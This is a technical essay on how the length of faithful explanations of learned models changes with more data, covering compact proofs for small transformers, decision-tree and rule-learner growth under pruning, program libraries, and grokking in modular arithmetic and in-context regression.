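These extras can be much longer than the rule. In the modular addition network with 100 arbitrary exceptions, the rule takes 72 bits and the corrections take about 2,000. If a network instead adds the two numbers on some questions and subtracts them on others, in no particular pattern, the two rules together take 144 bits, but a selector for choosing between them needs one bit per question, or 12,769 bits in all. Reporting only the rules would understate the length almost ninetyfold. In the paper's experiments on a variety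 of models, counting the omitted parts revealed large gaps between the reported length and the full length.

The paper concludes that local and approximate explanations help only when the selector, the adapter or the set of disagreements with the model is simple. This seems right for a user who has to know exactly where an explanation fails, but not for one who only needs the errors to stay within a tolerance.

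As with the inequality for a list of questions, a longer record of behaviour raises the lower bound on the explanation's length only if no short program can compute the added answers.

### Short explanations with long proofs

Researchers can usually consult the network, so their explanations don't have to be complete without it. In the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, for example, the program that checks a proof takes the weights as input. A proof's length is the length of this check, so a proof can be long even when the explanation is short.

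Their networks pick the largest of four numbers. Each network has one attention head, a component that gives a weight to every number in the input and passes on a mixture of them. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the mixture, and the head copies it to the output. The rule `max(a,b,c,d)` is 12 characters, or 96 bits. The networks are 99.92% accurate on average, so the rule agrees with them on that share of inputs. If an explanation may disagree with the network on up to 0.1% of inputs, this rule is a very short explanation of a typical network. It is hard to prove that the rule holds without trying all 16.8 million inputs.

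The proof that guarantees 95.31% uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average. It checks only simplified inputs, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the network is right on every simplified input that can be made from the numbers in an input, it is also right on that input.

Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, they find the worst case for each part of the calculation and add these together, even if the worst cases never occur at the same time. Suppose one part contributes +5 when the largest number is 60 and −5 when it is 10, and another part does the reverse. The true total is always 0, but the two worst cases add up to −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by regrouping the terms to keep more of each number's effects together. This raised the average guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with proofs of about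 the same length.

Errors without any known pattern were a bigger obstacle. The strength of the head's attention depends on a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. One pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number attended to, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so it leaves very little of the table unexplained. But the network stores this table as a product of several matrices, and multiplying them out makes the proof longer. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately has to allow for all the small leftover errors reinforcing one another. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless.

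Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, proofs that an explanation is correct could get longer as networks grow, even when the explanation stays short. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be tighter when the explanation fit the network better, meaning that the network's attention table was closer to the simple pattern.

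### Proofs for other networks

Yip and colleagues applied the approach to networks that learn modular addition. They found that one layer approximately computes an integral and used this to bound the layer's error without running it on every input. This check takes time proportional to the number of weights in the layer plus the number of inputs, whereas running the layer on every input takes time proportional to their product.

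In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Their explanation describes an idealised network with enough symmetry that running it on one pair is enough to establish its accuracy on all of them. They then bound how far the real network departs from the idealised one. Checking a network this way took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks.

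The check guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these and found that many did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of its terms. Networks that learn the same task may therefore need different explanations. An explanation from earlier research gave no guarantee for any of the 100 networks, but Wu and colleagues warn against reading too much into a poor guarantee. The earlier explanation described real properties of the networks, and some worst-case assumptions used to turn it into a proof may have been stricter than necessary.

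All these proofs require people to work out a strategy for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to build proofs from a crosscoder, a feature dictionary that covers several layers of a network at once. The proof limits the error layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the previous limit by the most that layer can magnify a difference, then adds any error the layer introduces. If each of six layers can double a difference, an error at the start can grow 64-fold by the end.

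The paper tested the idea on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The errors were too large to give a useful guarantee about the whole model, but the guarantees within single layers were informative. One source of error is that several features act on the same unit of the network. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a unit. Training the crosscoder to concentrate the effect on one feature raised this share to 80%, but also raised the error in rebuilding the internal states by 20%. The paper describes the method as not yet practical for large models, but says that other ways of dividing up the calculation should reduce the error.

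The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to bound every accidental interaction between the parts of a network, even those that don't affect its behaviour. ARC proposes to estimate the errors instead, by assuming that they have no pattern unless somebody has found one. For the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds. The estimates are not guarantees, and finding a new pattern can overturn them.

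ARC compares such explanations by adding the number of bits needed to state each one to the number of bits of behaviour it leaves unexplained, much as in a two-part code. One example is a logic circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. The observation that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, takes one bit to state and lowers the total to about 107. Adding that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other lowers the total to 23 and leaves nothing unexplained. For a network that has memorised facts, ARC would accept a lookup table as the explanation if no other explanation had a lower total.

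## Decision trees and rule learners given more data

Unlike a neural network, which someone has to explain after training, a decision tree is readable as soon as training ends. Researchers can therefore measure how its length changes as the training data increase.

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions in which every path ends at a leaf, which gives a prediction. In a bank's tree for loan applications, the first question might be whether the applicant has a job, and the follow-up questions would depend on the answer. Anyone who follows the tree gets the same prediction as the computer, so the tree is a faithful explanation of itself, with an error tolerance of zero.

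If a tree's questions come from a list of 32 yes-or-no questions, naming each one takes 5 bits. A tree with 8 leaves contains 7 questions. Naming them takes 35 bits, marking each of the tree's 15 points as a question or a leaf takes 15, and stating the leaves' predictions takes 8, for a total of 58 bits. A tree with 100 leaves takes 794 bits. The length is nearly proportional to the number of leaves, which is why most researchers count leaves or nodes instead.

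The count is still only an upper bound on the shortest explanation. Suppose a bank approves a loan if an applicant meets both conditions in any one of ten pairs. Ten short rules state this policy, but a tree that checks the pairs in turn must repeat the later checks on many branches and ends up with 2,047 leaves. Different trees can also give the same output for every input. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) describes an earlier method that finds such duplicates by reducing each tree to a simplified logical formula. Each reduction is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree, and this one suits only shallow trees.

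### Growing and pruning

Most programs grow a tree greedily. They start with all the training examples in one group and look for the question that best separates the classes. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for two classes is 2p(1−p), where p is the share of one class. If 50 of 100 borrowers repaid their loans, the impurity is 0.5. Suppose 45 of the 60 borrowers with jobs repaid, and 5 of the 40 without. Splitting them by whether they have a job lowers the average impurity to 0.31. The program uses the question that lowers impurity the most, then repeats the process within each group until every group contains a single class.

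This procedure fits mistakes in the data as readily as real patterns. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the tree needs extra leaves to isolate nearly all of them. A thousand examples contain about 50 wrong labels and ten thousand contain about 500, so the tree grows in proportion to the data even if the true rule has three questions. To counter this, the program prunes the tree by replacing branches that seem too little use to keep with single leaves.

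In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), Oates and Jensen tested how well five pruning methods work with the tree learner C4.5 on 19 public datasets. For each dataset, they trained on 5% of the available examples, then 10%, and so on up to 100%, and measured accuracy on held-out examples. They treated accuracy as level once the average of three neighbouring results came within 1% of the result for the full data. Then they fitted a straight line to the tree sizes beyond that point.

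On a dataset of Australian credit applications, accuracy peaked with a small number of training examples and then hardly changed, but under three of the five pruning methods, tree size kept growing almost linearly as examples were added.

With C4.5's default pruning, accuracy levelled off early for 16 of the 19 datasets, but the trees kept growing significantly. When Oates and Jensen randomly discarded the examples beyond the levelling-off point, the trees were 38% smaller on average and accuracy changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Accuracy rose on eight datasets and fell on eight.

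Random removal also explains much of the reduction in tree size from ROBUST-C4.5, a method John described in *Robust Decision Trees* that discards training examples that look like outliers. Oates and Jensen found that a large share of the reduction came just from having fewer examples. As a hypothetical example, suppose a full dataset gives a tree of 100 nodes, ROBUST-C4.5 gives one of 70, and randomly removing the same number of examples gives one of 78. Then having fewer examples accounts for 22 of the 30 nodes saved, or 73%.

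### Why pruning leaves noise in

Oates and Jensen traced part of the problem to a bias in reduced error pruning, one of the simplest methods. This method uses a separate set of pruning examples and works up from the bottom of the tree. At each question, it replaces the branch below with a single leaf if the leaf would make no more errors on those examples.

When the method reaches a question, it has already used the same examples to prune the branches below. Each replacement either lowered the number of errors in those branches or left it unchanged. The single leaf has not been adjusted in this way, so the comparison favours keeping the branches.

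Suppose 100 pruning examples reach a question, and their labels are coin tosses, so there is nothing to learn. A single leaf that predicts the more common label gets about 46 wrong on average. Now suppose the question leads to ten branches that receive ten examples each, and the method has already pruned each branch to a leaf that predicts its own local majority. Each leaf gets about 3.8 wrong on average, for a total of about 38. The method keeps the leaves because they seem to save eight errors. It would remove them only if no two had opposite majorities, and the probability of that is less than 2%. With twenty such branches, it is about 1 in 6,400.

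Elomaa and Kääriäinen (2011), in *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, proved a general version of this. When a tree fits pure noise, their upper limit on the probability of pruning it to a single leaf falls exponentially as the tree gets larger. Oates and Jensen reached a similar conclusion with a statistical model in 1999. Elomaa and Kääriäinen object that this model assumed all branches at a given depth have the same majority label, which almost never happens in the new proof.

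More training data therefore makes the problem worse if it produces a larger unpruned tree. Elomaa and Kääriäinen suggest this as a first explanation of the linear growth, though it depends on their conjecture that the relevant part of the tree grows linearly with the data. They warn against generalising, since reduced error pruning is rarely used in practice and other methods have different biases. Oates and Jensen are more confident that several common methods fail for the same reason. Their modified version of reduced error pruning controlled growth far better, which suggests that much of the extra length came from the pruning rather than the data.

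### Larger trees that predict better

Some growth does improve predictions. In *Overpruning Large Decision Trees*, Catlett (1991) compared trees trained on 3,000 or 5,000 examples with trees trained on half as many, in ten noisy domains including thyroid disorders, heart signals and the board game Othello. The trees trained on the full sets were about 30% to 90% larger, and they were significantly more accurate in every domain. In Othello, the error rate fell from 20.8% to 16.8%.

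Catlett then tested how much of the improvement came from the trees' size by cutting large trees down to the size of trees grown from a tenth of the data, a procedure he called overpruning. The cut trees were still more accurate than the small-sample trees in every domain, because more data had led to better choices of questions and better pruning. The uncut trees were more accurate still in nine of the ten domains, so larger size also explained part of the improvement.

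This seems to conflict with Oates and Jensen, but much of the conflict may come from how they defined level accuracy. In six of Catlett's ten domains, doubling the data reduced the error rate by less than one percentage point, so a 1% criterion could treat accuracy as having levelled off. For one thyroid disorder, the error rate fell from 0.91% to 0.56%, a small change in accuracy that removed 38% of the mistakes. *Modeling decision tree performance with the power law* (Frey and Fisher, 1999) found that a power law can describe how C4.5's error rate falls with more data. If so, improvements get smaller but don't stop at any particular point. Still, the small average change in accuracy when Oates and Jensen discarded data suggests that many of the extra leaves did little, at least for overall accuracy.

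Noise also affects the growth rate. Catlett's trees grew roughly in proportion to the amount of training data in the noisy domains, but on noise-free data from the Space Shuttle, their growth was closer to the cube root of that amount. At that rate, ten times as much data would make a tree just over twice as large.

Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, also got a different result from Oates and Jensen. They trained CART, a standard greedy learner, on increasingly large samples from three datasets of between 44,000 and 940,000 examples each. CART's trees grew to tens of thousands of nodes, and their accuracy kept improving. Oates and Jensen mostly used much smaller datasets, so the two results needn't contradict each other. Whether accuracy stops improving depends on the dataset, and the tree may keep growing either way.

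### The smallest good tree

A greedy program can miss a short tree even when the data are perfect. Suppose the right answer is yes when exactly one of A and B is true. Neither question helps on its own, so the program may start with an irrelevant question C that happens to separate the sample slightly better. It then has to repeat the four-leaf tree for A and B on both sides of C, which makes eight leaves instead of four.

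An optimal tree learner avoids this by searching for the best tree of a given size. The search is NP-hard, but recent algorithms reuse the solutions to repeated subproblems and can handle hundreds of thousands of examples if the tree is shallow. Van der Linden and colleagues compared optimal trees with CART on 109 datasets. With no depth limit, CART was very slightly more accurate on average than optimal trees with at most five levels of questions, but its trees were about five times as large. When both had the same limit of three, four or five levels, the optimal trees were more accurate by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points.

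Van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this difference disappears with more data, as some researchers had expected, by generating data from trees with eight leaves. With more than 1,000 examples, both CART and the optimal method predicted new cases perfectly, but CART used 11 leaves and the optimal method used eight. With ten thousand examples from a real dataset about electricity prices, the two had similar accuracy, but CART used over a hundred leaves and the optimal method used eight.

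The optimal trees stayed the same size because the researchers had limited them to three levels, and so to at most eight leaves. The real data still show that a tree can be more than ten times larger than it needs to be for its accuracy. But eight leaves may not be enough for everything there is to learn, since CART could overtake the optimal trees in accuracy when it had more data.

Other optimal learners charge for each leaf instead of setting a hard limit. They minimise

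share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of leaves

If λ is 0.01, each added leaf has to correct another 1% of the examples on average. With two classes, a single leaf is already right at least half the time, so the best tree can't have more than 51 leaves, however much data there is. Fixing λ is much like fixing an error tolerance. If an analyst lowers λ as data accumulate, to capture rarer patterns, the tree can grow again.

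In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) constructed every decision tree that fitted some training data perfectly. The smallest trees were often less accurate on new data than slightly larger ones.

Rudin, Semenova and colleagues ask how many models are nearly as good as the best one. They call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. For trees, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) defines the set as all trees that score at most 1 + ε times the best score, where lower is better. If the best score is 0.20 and ε is 0.05, the set contains every tree scoring 0.21 or less.

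*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that when the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one is large, it is likely to contain simple models. Roughly, if the set includes whole regions of similar functions, and simple functions are spread densely enough that every such region contains one, then some simple function must be nearly as good as the best complicated one. A researcher can therefore have evidence that a simple model exists before finding it.

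*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives a reason to expect such large sets. Noise makes complicated models overfit, and an analyst who notices this on held-out data then restricts the search to simpler models. A larger fraction of the models in this smaller class are close to the best, so an even simpler good model is likely to exist. Rudin concludes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that accuracy and simplicity need not conflict when there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones well. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, but it is easy to construct cases with extremely few.

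Researchers can now check some of this directly, because trees are one of the few kinds of model for which they can list the whole set of near-optimal models. The SORTeD method lists these trees and gives usable results even if stopped early, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) pursues more efficient ways to compute the sets.

A simple tree that predicts the data as well as a large tree doesn't necessarily explain the large tree. If each is 80% accurate on a yes-or-no question, they can disagree on up to 40% of cases. When choosing a model, you can pick the simple tree and avoid the long explanation. But someone who has to explain the large tree, perhaps because a bank has already used it to refuse loans, can't substitute the simple one without checking how often the two agree.

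### Rules that have to save bits

A rule learner produces a list of if-then statements that serves as its own explanation. RIPPER, a widely used rule learner from 1995, builds one rule at a time. It adds conditions until the rule covers no examples of the wrong class, trims the conditions using held-out examples, sets aside the examples the rule covers, and starts again on the rest.

RIPPER uses a two-part code to decide when to stop adding rules. The code's total length is the length of the rules plus the length of a list of their exceptions. RIPPER stops when this total is more than 64 bits longer than the shortest total so far, then deletes any rules that make the total longer.

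More data can justify more rules, just as it can justify a longer program in the definition of epiplexity. Suppose a rule takes 35 bits to write and covers a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 cases. A dataset of 1,000 examples probably does not contain the pattern, but a dataset of a million contains it about 100 times. Without the rule, each occurrence is an exception that takes about 20 bits to locate, so the rule saves nearly 2,000 bits.

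But the code should reject most noise. A rule that isolates one mislabelled example among a million needs enough conditions to exclude all the others, and writing those conditions takes about as many bits as locating the example directly.

In practice, the protection is incomplete. In *Large Datasets Lead to Overly Complex Models* (1998), Oates and Jensen extended their experiments to RIPPER and to C4.5rules, a program that converts trees into rules. They report that for rule learners as well as tree learners, model size often grew linearly with the amount of training data, even when accuracy did not improve significantly. One likely reason is that RIPPER builds its rules greedily from the examples left over from earlier rules. The later rules rest on few examples, and a search through many possible conditions can find chance patterns in them.

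### More tasks and a shared library

All these experiments add data for a single task. With more tasks, the length of the explanation depends on how much the tasks share. This is easier to see in programs than in trees because one program can call another.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns to solve tasks by writing short programs. It alternates between searching for solutions and looking through them for recurring fragments. If naming a fragment reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions, DreamCoder adds it to the library, and later solutions can use it in a single step. New library entries can build on old ones. Stitch, a successor, finds useful fragments much faster, and LILO combines Stitch with a language model.

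For example, suppose each task needs a program of 100 steps, written with ten basic commands. Ten steps are specific to the task, and the other 90 make up three 30-step routines that other tasks also use. With a library of these routines, each program shrinks to 13 steps, three of which call a routine. Suppose also that the number of different routines roughly triples whenever the number of tasks rises tenfold. As with a feature dictionary, naming a step takes more bits as the library grows.

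| Tasks | Routines | Library (bits) | All solutions (bits) | Total (bits) | Total without a library (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 40 | 6,800 | 7,300 | 14,100 | 33,200 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 25,300 | 91,300 | 116,600 | 332,200 |

The explanation's length per task falls from about 220 bits to 117, while its total length becomes 53 times as long. In this example, the library makes up most of the total at first but only about a fifth at the end, because every task adds at least ten steps of its own. The total would level off only if new tasks stopped needing anything of their own, for instance because one general program solved them all. The outcome also depends on how often tasks need new routines, which I have assumed.

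People sometimes write such a library by hand. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) studied ARC-AGI-2, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples of a hidden rule and asks for the answer to a new case. After analysing 1,000 training puzzles, the researchers wrote a library of 91 functions, about one for every eleven puzzles. They then gave a language model 120 puzzles they had not looked at while writing the library.

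The model solved 93 of the 120 when it only had to give the answer, but at most 68 when it had to write a program with the library, even with an additional search that modified its programs. Before that search was applied, the model generally did better when it could write ordinary Python instead, which the researchers attribute partly to its greater fluency in Python. The drop therefore doesn't show that 91 functions were too few.

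The researchers rarely had difficulty finding a program that fitted the worked examples. They found one for 106 puzzles, but the submitted programs failed on the new case in at least 38 of these. With so few examples, many programs fit, and most of them don't express the intended rule. These programs are also explanations of the puzzles, not of the language model, which may reach its direct answers in some other way.

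A rule base can grow without automatic learning, as XCON's did. Digital Equipment Corporation used this program from 1980 to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts should fit together. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, starting with fewer than a thousand and reaching several thousand by the late 1980s, as the company added products and the engineers found orders that the existing rules handled badly.

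People added these rules for reasons they could state, so pruning errors can't explain the growth. Much of it came from breadth, since a new product brings new parts and new restrictions on how they combine. Some of it may have been avoidable, because it is easier for an engineer in a hurry to add a special case than to rewrite fifty old rules around a common principle. The size of a hand-written rule base is therefore also only an upper bound on the length of the shortest faithful explanation.

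### Rare cases and fitted noise

A leaf count gives the same weight to a leaf that handles half of all cases and a leaf that handles one in a million. Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, propose an effective number of leaves that takes use into account. For a tree with N leaves, where leaf i receives a share Pᵢ of the training examples, it is

N_eff = N × (1 − Σ(Pᵢ − 1/N)²)

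If a tree has 100 leaves and uses them equally, its effective number of leaves is 100. If one leaf receives 90% of the examples and the other 99 share the rest equally, the effective number is about 20. Golea and colleagues prove a limit on a tree's error rate on new data that depends on this number rather than the total number of leaves. A large tree can therefore be simple in practice, and how simple it is can depend on the population it is applied to.

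This helps explain how trees can grow without losing accuracy, since many of the new leaves handle very few cases. But weighting leaves by use discounts a leaf that identifies a rare disease as much as one that fits a labelling mistake. Elomaa and Kääriäinen note that rules covering few training examples account for few of a model's decisions but most of its errors, and that removing them all harms the rest of the model.

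The number of examples behind a leaf helps show whether it reflects a real pattern or chance. If labels are fair coin tosses, five examples all have the same label one time in 16, so about 60 of a thousand five-example leaves would look consistent by chance. Fifty examples would almost never agree by chance, so ten times as much data can settle whether a doubtful five-example leaf is real. But the larger dataset also includes cases ten times rarer, with about five examples each, and the leaves for these are just as doubtful.

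A more direct test is to train again on fresh data. A leaf for a real rare case should reappear in some form, while a leaf that fitted a labelling mistake should not. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute. Missing a dangerous drug interaction that affects one patient in 10,000 lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points, far too little to detect in experiments like those of Oates and Jensen.

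An exact explanation of an existing tree also has to cover the noise the tree fitted, just as an explanation of a network has to cover the network's mistakes.

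## Small networks that replace a long list with a short rule

A greedy tree learner chooses each question once and afterwards does little more than prune branches. A neural network adjusts all its weights throughout training, so it can store its training examples first and later replace them with a rule. Small networks that do this are the best evidence that more data, or more breadth, can shorten an explanation.

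### From a table to rotations

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs of numbers (about 3,800). After about 1,400 passes through these pairs, the network had memorised them but still did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

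Before the switch, an explanation that includes the network's mistakes could be nearly as long as the full 87,000-bit table, but afterward the nine-character rule predicts almost every answer.

The rule doesn't say how the network gets its answers, which turns out to involve rotation. Picture a clock face with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, start at the top, move the hand 100 marks and then another 50. The hand passes the top once and stops at mark 37, so the circle takes care of the remainder. The network uses several such clocks at once. Each has a frequency k, which means that adding one to a number moves the hand k marks. With w = 2πk/113, the calculation has four steps:

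1. The input layer converts a and b into positions on the circle: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers combine these into the position of the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer turns the hand back by c. This gives a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
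4. The output layer adds up the scores from all the clocks, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With a single clock, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer always scores 0.998, so the margin is very small. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely has five clocks, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

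To check this account, the researchers removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts the account leaves out were slightly hurting the network's performance. The account is still approximate, because the five frequencies explain 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 79 of the 512 units in its middle layer don't closely fit the expected pattern.

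The four steps take about a page to write down, however many pairs the network saw. Networks differ in their choice of frequencies, and picking 5 of the 56 distinct ones takes about 22 bits. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with other shares of the data:

| Share of pairs used in training | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Frequencies used |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | Stays low for all 40,000 passes | – |
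| 30% | Rises after a delay | 5 in the main network, 3 or 4 in four others |
| 40% | Rises after a delay | 4 |
| 50% | Rises after a delay | 5 |
| 60% | Rises at once | 4 |
| 70% | Rises at once | 3 |
| 80% | Rises at once | 2 |
| 90% | Rises at once | 4 |

Once a network has learned to add, more data doesn't seem to lengthen the explanation of how it adds. The dip at 80% may not mean much, since the table has only one network for each share above 30%. The two frequencies in the 80% network also explain just 64% of the variation in its output scores. The training method made more difference than the amount of data. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, used between five and nine frequencies.

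The rotation method also appears outside transformers that read numbers as symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model (a type of image generator) that learned to add from pictures.

### Why more data favours the rule

Nanda and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. The rotation method needs smaller weights in total than the memorised table, so weight decay gradually moves the network towards it. Each additional pair increases the total weight needed for the table but not for the rotation method.

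This would explain why networks need stronger weight decay to generalise on a smaller table. With 53 in place of 113, there are only 2,809 possible questions, and the networks never generalised at the original weight decay but did at five times that level. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the memorised solution was small enough to persist under the weaker weight decay.

With 401 in place of 113, however, networks trained on 10% of the pairs memorised them and never generalised, even though 10% of that table is about 16,000 pairs, more than the whole table for 113. Networks trained on 20% generalised at once. At least with these settings, the share of the table a network saw was a better guide to whether it would generalise than the number of pairs.

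Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how soon networks switch from memorising to generalising. He trained simpler networks, without attention, on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of width, share of data used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised. Doubling the share of data used for training made the switch come about four times sooner, while doubling the width made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. Nearly all the networks switched with weight decay at 1 or above, compared with fewer than 60% at the weakest setting. These figures show when the rule takes over, but they don't measure the length of an explanation before or after the switch.

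*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes the switch as a race between memorising and generalising. It times memorisation alone by training networks on random answers, where there is no rule to find. It also compares the number of bits in the training answers with the number the network can store. The answers for the 3,800 pairs above come to about 26,000 bits.

### Measuring the rise and fall

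Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method develops gradually, although the switch looks sudden from outside. They tracked how well the network did on its training pairs with the five key frequencies removed. This performance got steadily worse between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, which means the network was relying more and more on rotation even for pairs it had memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low because the memorised answers still interfered, then jumped between 9,400 and 14,000 passes as the network shed them. During the long middle period, a faithful account of the network's internal steps has to describe both methods.

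DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, estimated the length of a network's description throughout training. They rounded the weights and replaced large weight matrices with simpler approximations, as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed tolerance, then compressed the result with an ordinary file compressor. They simplified the weights first because most of what raw weights store is random detail left over from the starting values and the training process, so compressing them directly reveals almost nothing. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than the compressed raw weights.

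When networks were trained on modular addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, their compressed size rose as they memorised and fell as they generalised. A looser tolerance made all the compressed files smaller, but their size still rose and fell. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularisation memorised their training pairs and stayed large for the rest of training, so longer training alone did not shorten the description.

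The tolerance applies only to the loss on the training data, so a compressed copy of a memorising network can give different wrong answers from the original on unseen questions. A faithful explanation would have to reproduce the original's wrong answers, so the method probably understates how much the explanation shortens. The compressed files are also still weights, which nobody could read as an explanation.

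Other measures also fall, though not always at the same time. In networks that add modulo 53, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the number of features drops abruptly at the switch. The learning coefficient, which in singular learning theory measures how precisely the weights must be specified to keep the loss from rising, increases early in training and then declines smoothly. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports that geometric and algorithmic measures of complexity fall together. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) tested another measure on three tasks. It fell between memorisation and generalisation, but on one task it briefly rose again afterwards.

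Weight size is a weaker guide. Kataria tracked a delayed switch from memorising to generalising in 14 networks. The overall size of the weights shrank between the two stages in all 14, typically to 42% of its earlier value. But DeMoss and colleagues point out that small weights can still hold a lot of fine detail.

### Thousands of regression problems or one formula

Modular addition is a single task, but Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is defined by a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example of a task consists of eight inputs x and a target y = w·x + noise. The transformer receives up to 16 examples from one task and has to predict each target from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks at random and trained only on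 those, with fresh examples each time.

One way to make the predictions is to store every w in the training set, check how well each one fits the examples so far, and average them with more weight on those that fit best. No method does better on the training tasks, but it fails on new ones. The other way is ridge regression, a standard formula that estimates w directly from the examples:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

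Here X and y hold the inputs and targets seen so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. An explanation based on the first method must include the stored list, which for 16,384 tasks is about 131,000 numbers, or about a million bits at eight bits each. The formula takes one line for any number of tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's accuracy closely matched that of the stored list. With more tasks it became more like ridge regression. The effect of adding examples per task changed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. From about a thousand tasks up to the threshold, more examples made the transformer less like ridge regression, but above the threshold they made it more like ridge regression, even though the stored list would have given a lower training loss. More data can therefore move a network towards a long explanation or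 a short one, depending on the breadth of its tasks.

A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Adding layers or width raised the threshold, presumably because a larger network has room for a longer list. Weight decay lowered it. Lengthening w from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time, to about 33,000 and then 66,000. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover all the possibilities, which grows exponentially with the length of w.

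Neither description fits closely when the number of tasks is above 64 but well below the threshold. Raventós and colleagues tried blurring the stored list so that each w stands for a small region around it, but the transformer still did better on new tasks. A faithful explanation of such a network may be more complicated than either description. Ridge regression also describes only the transformer's outputs. The researchers didn't investigate how its layers compute them, and an explanation of that could be much longer than one line.

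### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between the two methods as a trade between accuracy and simplicity. In their account, the network's output is a weighted average of what the stored list and the general method would predict. The weights depend on the odds in favour of the list after N training steps:

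log odds = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_list^β − K_rule^β)

ΔL is how much lower the list's average loss is on the training tasks, and the two K terms are the complexities of the methods. To estimate K, the researchers ran several compression programs on the code and data for each method and took the size of the smallest resulting file. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the outputs of trained transformers.

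Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network uses the general method. But the list has the lower training loss, and evidence for it builds up as training continues. With a middling number of tasks, the network learns the general method first and then switches to memorising. In that case, longer training makes the explanation longer, the reverse of what happens with modular addition. Memorising doesn't help a network that has learned to add, because the rule already gives the right answer to every training question.

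With only three adjustable constants, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions across many regression experiments, and it did about as well on two other kinds of task. Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which the memorised list replaces the general method. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the general method last four times as long. Adding tasks also shrinks ΔL, because a longer list comes closer to covering every possible task, and the smaller ΔL further delays the return to memorising.

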